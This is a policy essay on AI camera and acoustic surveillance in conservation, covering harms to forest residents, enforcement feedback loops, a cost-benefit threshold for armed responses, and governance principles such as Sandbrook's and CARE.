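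Stored records can affect people who have done nothing wrong. An activist near Kruger, whom the reporters call Anika, noticed that the cameras had logged her truck twice. She now wonders whether driving to a meeting about land rights could get her plate flagged. A community leader nearby told the same reporters that tighter security had made some residents feel "safer and freer". Two accounts aren't enough to tell which reaction is more common, and nobody appears to have done a survey on the number-plate system.

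It is also hard to find out what happens to the records. Ngwenya's team asked four South African agencies who controls the surveillance data and who can see it, and none had released any records by the time the article appeared. The national parks agency told the team its policy on surveillance technology was "highly confidential". South African law requires an explanation when an automated system makes a decision about someone, according to Nerushka Bowan, a technology lawyer, but it allows exemptions for security.

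Faster alerts could make encounters safer or more dangerous. Johan Jooste, the retired general who designed Kruger's anti-poaching strategy, told Ngwenya that surveillance and early warning were meant to avoid unexpected contact and exchanges of fire. He was defending his own work and gave no figures. Still, his argument is plausible, and it fits the case at Similipal, where a large group surrendered after a camera alert. But an alert can also send armed guards after someone before anybody has asked who the person is or what rights they have.

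AI probably makes it much cheaper to watch each person, although nobody appears to have measured this. An AI camera at Similipal costs 45,000 rupees. If it lasts three years and photographs people 1,000 times a month (both invented figures), each picture costs 1.25 rupees, not counting staff and the network. A tracker at Udanti-Sitanadi, who earns about 10,000 rupees a month, would have to record 8,000 sightings a month to match that cost.

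Cheaper monitoring may lead to more of it. Pérez-Ortiz describes a similar rebound in transport. Self-driving technology cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average, but after counting manufacturing, extra travel and infrastructure, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones. Likewise, a forest department might buy three times as many cameras if each cost half as much.

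### What AI could reduce

Guards who know whom they are looking for don't have to search a whole village. According to Schramski and colleagues, when someone killed an animal inside Kruger, armed rangers often raided homes instead of investigating. A clear photograph could have spared many of those households a raid. But there appears to be no evidence that AI has reduced searches anywhere. Similipal's officials praise house raids based on photographs, but they have not published how many homes staff searched before and after the cameras arrived, or how often staff found nothing.

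Better targeting might not reduce the number of searches. Suppose guards search 100 houses after each of two killings a year, or 200 in all. With cameras, they need to search only five houses per case, but the cameras produce 40 cases a year. Armed guards still enter 200 homes, though they may find more guns and search fewer innocent families.

AI might also make operators less dependent on informers, who may lie about a neighbour or suffer for telling the truth. News reports had accused WWF of organising and sometimes running networks of informers in Indigenous communities. Pillay and colleagues found that WWF had supported the use of informers in some countries but had not set up or run such networks. They added that they would be surprised if government anti-poaching agencies did not rely on informers.

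None of the cases shows an operator giving up informers after it installed AI. At Similipal, officials credited intelligence as well as cameras for their largest operation. Informers can also report on the operator, as they did when some of Similipal's staff hid elephant deaths. Cameras under the department's control would be a poor replacement for informers.

### Watching small farmers while mines expand

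Critics of conservation technology argue that it monitors poor people while leaving larger causes of damage alone. *Automating violence* (Parris-Piper, Dressler and colleagues, 2022) makes this case with evidence from Palawan, a forested island in the Philippines, drawing on policy documents and Dressler's two decades of fieldwork.

From 2016 to 2021, the American aid agency USAID, the nonprofit Conservation International and Philippine agencies ran Protect Wildlife, a $22 million project on the island. The project set up 80 camera traps, with software that identifies species, and gave rangers an app for photographing and reporting suspected wildlife crimes. In the north, the technology company Huawei and the nonprofit Rainforest Connection put old smartphones in the treetops. The phones transmit forest sounds, and an AI system checks them for chainsaws, axes and other signs of logging or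 hunting.

Many Indigenous families on Palawan clear small plots, farm them for a while and then let the forest grow back. Philippine law allows them to clear regrown, or secondary, forest on ancestral land they hold title to, but rangers often treat it as a crime anyway. Parris-Piper and colleagues think that patrols who talk to people are less likely to make this mistake than authorities who act on the sound of an axe.

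Meanwhile, the island's authorities were making room for industry. Companies had planted 3,591 hectares of oil palm in the south and planned to expand to more than 15,000. The nickel company Rio Tuba wanted to add 3,548 hectares to its 990-hectare mine, on a mountain sacred to the Pala'wan people. The planned addition later shrank to about 2,500 hectares, apparently after protests. Some of the nickel may end up in the same kinds of device that monitor the forest. In 2021 the provincial council that had helped to run Protect Wildlife announced a review of the island's strictest conservation zones, and it expected the review to ease restrictions on many industries.

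The study shows that the same authorities promoted sensors and mining in the same places. Parris-Piper and colleagues say they are not "demonstrating clear causality". They describe harms the sensors could cause, but no case in which a sensor led to a prosecution. They also do not show that the island would have had less mining without the project.

The project's defenders could reply that rangers have no power to stop a mine the government has approved, and that poachers still threaten wildlife. This is a fair defence of the rangers but a weaker one of the council, which had a say in both the wildlife project and the mine. Technical limits don't explain the choice of what to monitor either, because a satellite can detect an open mine more easily than a family's plot.

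The same pattern existed without AI. The planning document for the UNDP project in the Congo named logging roads and oil palm plantations as major threats to wildlife, yet a logging company and a palm oil company were listed as co-financing partners. The companies received no UNDP money, but UNDP's investigators found no sign that anyone had made the required checks on them. In the United States, by contrast, regulators use monitoring data to police factories. Whether a system monitors villagers or companies therefore depends on what officials and donors decide to look for.

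### Could AI enforcement make conflict worse?

Pérez-Ortiz hypothesises that AI enforcement could make a park more violent over time. AI would make hunters easier to detect, so they would move elsewhere, become better organised or arm themselves more heavily, and the authorities would respond with more force. Attacks on rangers would then increase, and the authorities would use them to justify still more force.

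Funding could keep the cycle going, because arrests and seizures are easy to count and show to donors, which draws money to enforcement and away from work with communities. Residents who feel watched become less willing to help, so the park relies even more on surveillance. Under this hypothesis, a system could find more poachers every year while the park became harder to protect.

Pérez-Ortiz says researchers have extensively documented these feedbacks in militarised conservation. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI strengthens them. Pérez-Ortiz also proposes that AI built for narrow goals tends to destabilise complex systems like these, and presents this broader claim as one that evidence could disprove.

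The evidence on funding is mixed. The US Fish and Wildlife Service spent more than $100 million on fighting wildlife trafficking between 2002 and 2018. More than 90% went to law enforcement and managing protected areas, according to research that Schramski and colleagues cite. Most of that spending came before the AI systems in the table, so AI can't explain enforcement's large share. Around Kruger, Annette Hübschle of the University of Cape Town sees a renewed focus on "hard power", which she traces to foreign donors withdrawing and community programmes losing their funding. This differs from the process Pérez-Ortiz describes, in which successful enforcement attracts the money.

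More evidence supports the idea that surveillance can make a park's neighbours less willing to cooperate. Villagers at Corbett burned camera traps after the misuse of the 2017 photograph. In Uganda, the conservation scientist Taddeo Rusoke told ZAM that militarised enforcement had eroded much of the trust that earlier community work had built. Neither example involved an AI alert.

The hypothesis would look weaker if parks that adopted AI saw fewer deaths among rangers and residents, and if villagers there kept reporting poachers. No operator in the table appears to publish figures on both deaths and villagers' reports.

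## How the objectives of such systems could be set

When a camera reports a person on a forest trail at night, someone has to decide whether to send armed rangers. A simple rule can help. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a genuine target, *B* the benefit of stopping one, and *H* the harm of confronting a lawful user. Sending the rangers does more good than harm on average only if

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

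If *B* is 100 and *H* is 20, the threshold is 20/120, so the rangers should go only if the chance that the person is a hunter is more than about 17%. If the operator leaves *H* out, the threshold is zero, and any chance above zero justifies an armed patrol. No operator at Similipal, in Uganda or in Madhya Pradesh appears to have published a value for *H*.

The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to work out when a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease. Their version assumes that no further test is available. Rangers often have further tests, such as looking at a second picture or checking whether villagers are allowed to gather firewood on that trail, and these should come first because they harm nobody.

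In the invented Similipal example, *p* is the probability that a person is an armed hunter, not the model's confidence that it has detected a person. Only 3% of the people photographed were armed hunters, so an alert alone fell far short of the threshold. Of those an official then picked out as suspects, 22% were hunters, which was just enough to meet it.

*B* should also account for what happens to the hunter. In the medical version, the benefit is the net effect of treatment on a sick patient, including side effects. If rangers shoot a man who was snaring a deer for his family, *B* could be negative.

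### How a milder response changes the threshold

The table gives invented values for three responses.

| Response | *B* | *H* | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unarmed guard talks to the person | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| An armed patrol stops the person | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| An armed team raids a home at night | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Talking to a woman collecting firewood does her little harm, so it is worthwhile even if she is probably innocent. Having this option also raises the probability needed to justify an armed patrol. At a *p* of 20%, the patrol has a net value of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4, while the conversation has a net value of 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 2 = 6.4. The patrol becomes the better choice only above 23%, so it is no longer justified for the suspects with a 22% chance of being hunters. Sandbrook and colleagues reach a similar result with their test of necessity, which rules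 out an intrusive method if a gentler one would work. An unarmed guard should not approach a man with a visible gun, but *p* is high in that case, so the patrol is the better choice.

### Who should choose the value of *H*

A forest department gets the credit for stopping hunters, but residents suffer the wrongful confrontations. If the department sets *H* at 5 instead of 20, the threshold for sending an armed patrol falls below 5%. A herder who has spent a night in custody might set *H* at 100, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

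*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) explains that any threshold implies a ratio between the two kinds of error, so setting a threshold involves choosing a ratio even if nobody writes the number down. If staff follow up every alert when 3% of the people photographed are hunters, they are acting as if stopping one hunter were worth confronting 32 lawful people.

Philadelphia's probation department used a model to predict which people on probation would go on to commit homicide. It decided, and put in writing, that missing one of them was ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009) used that ratio to check the model. In a test on 33,190 people, the model missed 198 of 348 future homicides and wrongly flagged 2,193 people. If each miss counts as ten wrongful flags, the model's errors total 4,173, compared with 3,480 for flagging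 nobody. By the department's own values, using the model was worse than flagging nobody, though it would have been better at a ratio above about 15 to 1. Outsiders could work this out only because the ratio was public.

Stakeholders usually agree on such a ratio quickly, according to *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021), although different groups might choose different ratios. How quickly they agree may depend on who takes part. A meeting of forest officers would probably settle on a value for *H* sooner than a meeting that included herders and women who gather firewood. Residents should not choose the value alone either, since some of them may profit from poaching and people elsewhere also want the animals to survive.

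### Letting the law and the state set the aim

One view is that elected governments should decide what a monitoring system is for, and operators should follow that decision. One reason is that tigers matter to people far beyond the nearest village. Sandbrook and colleagues also point out that environmental laws exist partly to settle how far a state may restrict people's rights in order to protect nature. Citizens can challenge a law in court and vote out the ministers responsible for it, but they have no such power over a charity or a software company.

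The state is often a party to the dispute. In much of India, the forest department claims the land, keeps the boundary map and runs the cameras. Forest residents are also a small minority of voters, and a law can permit monitoring that helps oppress them.

A defender of this view could reply that many of the problems come from ignoring the law. An operator that followed the Forest Rights Act would withhold penalties for farming on land with a pending claim. This is a good reply in India, but it doesn't help people whose national law gives them no right to use the forest they live in.

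### Counting harm to residents as a cost

The threshold rule treats harm to residents as a cost to weigh against benefits. A patrol planner such as PAWS could do the same by subtracting a term from the value of each cell:

$$U_v(c_v) - \lambda h_v(c_v)$$

Here *h* is the burden that patrolling puts on residents, and λ is the weight the planner gives it. Suppose a cell beside a village has a value of 0.40 and a burden of 0.30, while a remote cell has a value of 0.30 and a burden of 0.05. If λ is 0, the planner prefers the cell beside the village. If λ is 1, the scores are 0.10 and 0.25, and the planner prefers the remote cell. The preference switches at λ = 0.4. *Face Recognition* (2024) proposes a similar comparison for police use of face recognition, and counts the loss of a right such as privacy as a harm.

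This approach has a problem when a species is near extinction. If only 20 animals are left, an operator might set *B* at 10,000. With *H* still at 20, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and rangers could confront about 500 lawful people for every hunter they stopped. Most of those people would come from the same few villages.

*B* should measure only what a response adds to the next best option. If guards could stay close to the 20 animals instead of stopping everyone on the village paths, the stops might add a benefit of only 100, and the threshold would return to 17%. Harassment can also harm wildlife later, because neighbours who resent the rangers may stop reporting hunters. *Data justice and biodiversity conservation* notes that conservation is thought more likely to succeed where people see it as fair.

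These points make the extreme result less likely but do not rule it out. The rule would still allow confronting hundreds of innocent people if that were the only way to save the species. A more ordinary problem is that nobody has measured the harm at Similipal or around the PAWS parks, and unmeasured harm tends to be counted as zero.

### Treating rights as limits

Another view is that some acts are wrong no matter how large the benefit. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) observes that needlessly jailing defendants before trial harms them and arguably violates their rights. It leaves open how to weigh a risk of harm against a risk of violating a right.

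Any patrol might stop an innocent person, so if people had an absolute right never to face that risk, rangers could not patrol at all. The limits therefore work better if they apply to acts that officials control. A ranger who cannot be certain that a man is a hunter can still be sure not to beat him. A department can also refuse to evict anyone whose claim is pending, search a home without a warrant or post a suspect's picture before trial. The threshold rule could then govern the remaining choices.

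Objectives are harder to set when a species is nearly extinct. Suppose its last 20 animals live where 40 families have recognised rights to gather, and hunters pose as gatherers. Pérez-Ortiz argues that designers should treat ecological limits as constraints in their own right, and that some functions of nature are irreplaceable. Extinction is permanent, while a family could recover from a season without firewood. If designers treat both the animals' survival and the families' rights as absolute, there may be no acceptable policy.

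A defender of absolute rights could point out that the state has other options. It could guard the animals directly or, if the families agree, pay them to gather elsewhere for two years. But if the families refused every offer, the defender would have to accept that the species might die out.

Many people, including Sandbrook and colleagues, would allow more surveillance in an emergency. But the department that wants extra powers may also be the one that declares the emergency. To limit this risk, scientists outside the department could confirm the emergency, and the powers could end on a fixed date. Even then, an emergency that might justify more cameras and a temporary closure would not justify beatings or burning homes.

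### Giving affected people a share of the decision

Residents know things about *H* that officials do not, such as which paths women use and how much a lost day's gathering harms a family. They also have to live with the result. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) goes further and argues that Indigenous peoples themselves must assess the benefits and harms of using data about them.

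People who set the question themselves may also use the cameras to study a different problem. *Indigenous‐Led Analysis of Important Subsistence Species Response to Resource Extraction* (Carroll, Grey and colleagues) describes a camera-trap study that members of Whitefish Lake First Nation in Canada conceived. They consulted Elders about moose, and outside scientists helped with the statistics. The study looked at how industry affects animals the community depends on for food, whereas most forest cameras in India serve a department that wants to know how villagers affect wildlife.

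Sandbrook and colleagues warn that most residents of a community may support a surveillance system that puts a minority at risk. They add that it may be unclear who has the authority to consent, and that few women attend village consultations on conservation in north India. At Corbett, the cameras frightened the women, but a vote among the men could well have approved them.

Villagers can share in the decision without a majority vote. Women and herders could meet separately and have their own seats on a committee, and some protections could be outside the majority's power to remove. No village vote should be able to authorise guards to pass around a picture of a woman in the forest. Divisions within the village are also a weak argument for leaving the choice to the forest department, which has its own interests and knows less about the village. Participation can range from collecting data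 to deciding the response, and a share in deciding the response matters most here.

These four views are partly compatible. Rights can rule out some responses, and the others can be ranked by comparing their costs. Residents can help set the weights, but they need a law that requires the operator to use those weights.

### The Sandbrook principles

Sandbrook and colleagues propose seven principles for anyone who uses monitoring technology in conservation:

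1. Acknowledge that it can affect people.
2. Use it only where it is necessary and proportionate.
3. Assess all its possible effects on people.
4. Seek consent from those it may observe or affect.
5. Be open and accountable about its use.
6. Respect people's rights and vulnerabilities.
7. Protect the data.

An assessment should always be able to end in a decision not to install anything, which would be a real change for a department that has already bought 500 cameras.

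The seven researchers developed the principles at a one-day workshop, then invited comments from technology users on an online forum for 12 days. They do not mention asking the people whom the devices photograph. They call the principles provisional and want others to test them.

The 2018 survey on human bycatch, which Sandbrook and colleagues cite, shows why advance planning matters. More than half of the researchers who had pictures of illegal activity had given them to the authorities, but only 27% of all respondents had a plan for such situations.

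*Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* (2026) adapts the seven principles to AI. It warns that there is "little oversight of whose values or interests are reflected" in the design of these systems. It also notes that removing someone's data from a trained model is difficult even after the operator has deleted the picture, a problem that ordinary cameras don't have.

Neither set of principles appears to have been tested in a published field trial, so nobody knows whether operators who follow them do less harm. The next step may come from IUCN. Sandbrook is helping it carry out its 2025 resolution on AI, according to the University of Cambridge Conservation Research Institute.

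### The CARE principles

CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted the principles at a workshop in Botswana in 2018. They wanted to balance the open data movement, which encourages scientists to make data easy to find and reuse but pays little attention to the people the data describes. Under CARE, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and decide how others may use it.

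Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data to include information about Indigenous territories, no matter who collects it. By that definition, a satellite image of a Kuy family's resin trees in Prey Lang and a camera-trap picture of a tiger on a tribe's land are both Indigenous data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) adds that CARE is a minimum standard, that it covers data collected in the past, and that a people's own rules take priority where they exist.

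*Not All Stress Is the Same*, a study of the Tsimane people of Bolivia, provides a working example of CARE in health research. Anyone who wants to reuse its data must explain the purpose, the security measures and the possible benefits to the communities, and an advisory council of Tsimane community members reviews the request. A similar council could review requests for forest pictures, though a refusal might then cause the police to lose a suspect, rather than just denying a researcher a dataset.

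The Global Indigenous Data Alliance reports that many institutions and governments have adopted the CARE principles, but conservation businesses seem to lag behind. *Towards high-integrity biodiversity credits* examined suppliers of credits that pay for protecting nature. Only about half had full procedures for free, prior and informed consent, and none stated that its use of data followed CARE or a comparable policy.

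Collective control also does not by itself protect people from others in their own community, as the Corbett case shows. If the village had owned the 2017 photograph, its leaders could have stopped the forest department from keeping it, but the woman in it would still have needed protection from other villagers.

### Consent before installation

Villages can be asked for consent even when surveillance is used for law enforcement. This use is usually exempted on the grounds that poachers would avoid a camera they knew about, but a village can agree to a system without learning where each device is. Sandbrook and colleagues recommend signs at the entrances to a monitored area, in several languages if necessary, and say the signs need not give the devices' exact locations. They also want each device to carry its owner's name and contact details, and show a Parks Canada camera labelled this way.

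An agreement could cover what the cameras look for, who sees the pictures and what rangers may do after an alert. It should also have an end date, because consent soon loses its meaning if residents can never withdraw it. Simlai's lawyers asked the court for safeguards that included notice and consent, but the case ended without a ruling on either.

Research and community projects have a longer record of obtaining consent than enforcement agencies do. The Prey Lang network agreed terms with its university partners before collecting data, and the arrangement held for years. There appears to be no comparable public agreement between villagers and a department that runs AI cameras to catch poachers.

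### Deleting pictures and limiting what police receive

An operator that only wants to count animals can delete pictures of people automatically. Conservation AI, the hosted platform that Fergus and his colleagues have since retired, had a similar protocol. Staff blurred or removed pictures of people, depending on the partner, and hid number plates. Nobody could share a picture without the partner organisation's permission. No partner formally rejected the protocol, but several organisations decided against the platform after early meetings, perhaps because the pictures would leave their country.

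The same project shows that such a rule is hard to follow. Stolen cameras kept sending pictures that showed the thieves, and Fergus mentions unpublished reports that pictures of poaching led to prosecutions in Uganda and the United Kingdom. Staff evidently kept some pictures of people because they were useful. Fergus reports no test of whether the blurring protected anyone.

Deleting pictures of people can also hurt those it is meant to protect. A herder who says rangers beat him may need the picture that shows where they met. One solution is to lock pictures of people away for a few months, let only a court or complaints body see them, and then delete them.

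Sandbrook and colleagues suggest that operators outside government give the state data about people only under a legitimate prior agreement, on a legal warrant or when someone's life is in immediate danger. Ideally, an agreement would bar police from using the data. But they admit that such agreements often make everything the property of the state, and local law required the Snow Leopard Trust to hand over its pictures.

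These limits do little if the operator is an enforcement agency, as in Uganda. The useful limit there would be on what the pictures can be used for. A law could restrict them to wildlife cases, and an outside auditor could check who had opened each file.

### What owning the computer settles

In November 2026, Fergus showed that it is now practical for field organisations to run camera alerts on their own computers. In bench tests, Trap Tracker RT sent an alert about six seconds after a picture finished uploading. It processed 19 pictures a minute, more than a typical camera network sends, on hardware roughly comparable to a laptop and without a graphics card.

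Pictures can leave the site even when the model runs locally. If the cameras send them by email, every picture passes through the email company's servers. To keep them on site, the organisation has to receive them over its own network and send alerts through its own mail server. Even then, an alert that reaches a ranger's phone may travel over a commercial network. Fergus plans text-only alerts so that the picture can stay on site.

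A fully local system sends no pictures to foreign servers, which makes it easier to comply with laws in countries such as Kenya and Uganda on sending personal data abroad. It also keeps producing alerts if a university closes its service, as happened with Conservation AI. But the organisation running it has to provide reliable power, updates, backups and security, which small groups may struggle to afford.

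Local ownership doesn't determine what the alerts are for. Fergus acknowledges this, but argues that local control gives decisions about recipients, labels and storage to an organisation "accountable to the local context". Whether that is true depends on the organisation, since a community association may answer to residents, while a forest department may answer mainly to ministers in the state capital.

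Storing pictures locally can increase some risks. Trap Tracker RT keeps the original pictures on the local computer, and its web interface has no login. Fergus therefore restricts the interface to that machine, but anyone with access to the machine could presumably open the files. At Corbett, junior guards on good terms with village men could already get at the pictures, which would have been out of their reach on a server in Britain.

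Five organisations in the United Kingdom and Kenya use the program, though Fergus reports no measurements from their sites. One, a community association, monitors wildlife in Nairobi's Karura Forest with about ten cameras. Another, Project PARC, uses three cameras to reduce conflict with elephants. When a camera detects an elephant, the alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well that the project shares with local people. A false alarm there might waste some water, so *H* is close to zero and the threshold can be very low. None of the five reports using the program to catch people.

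### Complaints and measures of success

Independent complaints have produced some results. After Baka communities complained about the project at Messok Dja, the United Nations agency that supported it opened an investigation, and the investigators found the communities' accounts credible. However, the agency had no power to prosecute guards. At Corbett, by contrast, the state asked the reserve's own director to investigate, and no findings appear to have followed.

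A complaints body would be more useful if it could see alert logs, patrol tracks and stored pictures, so that someone in Charles Oyaka's position would not depend on the wildlife authority to release them. It would also need to protect complainants, since some may have been where the department says they should not be.

Managers also need a measure of success other than arrests. People have tried using forest loss in Peru and goose numbers at Kakadu, with encouraging but uncertain results. The simulation of American water inspections suggests that the choice of measure also affects where officials go.

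For a system that sends rangers after people, the operator could also publish what happened after every 100 alerts it acted on, including how many people were breaking the law, how many lawful users the rangers stopped, how many homes they searched without finding anything and whether anyone was hurt. If 12 of 100 armed responses led to a hunter, the department would know that *p* was about 12%, below the 17% threshold, and that it should try a milder response first. Rangers might leave wrongful stops out of their records to improve these figures, so the complaints body should compare the records with residents' reports.
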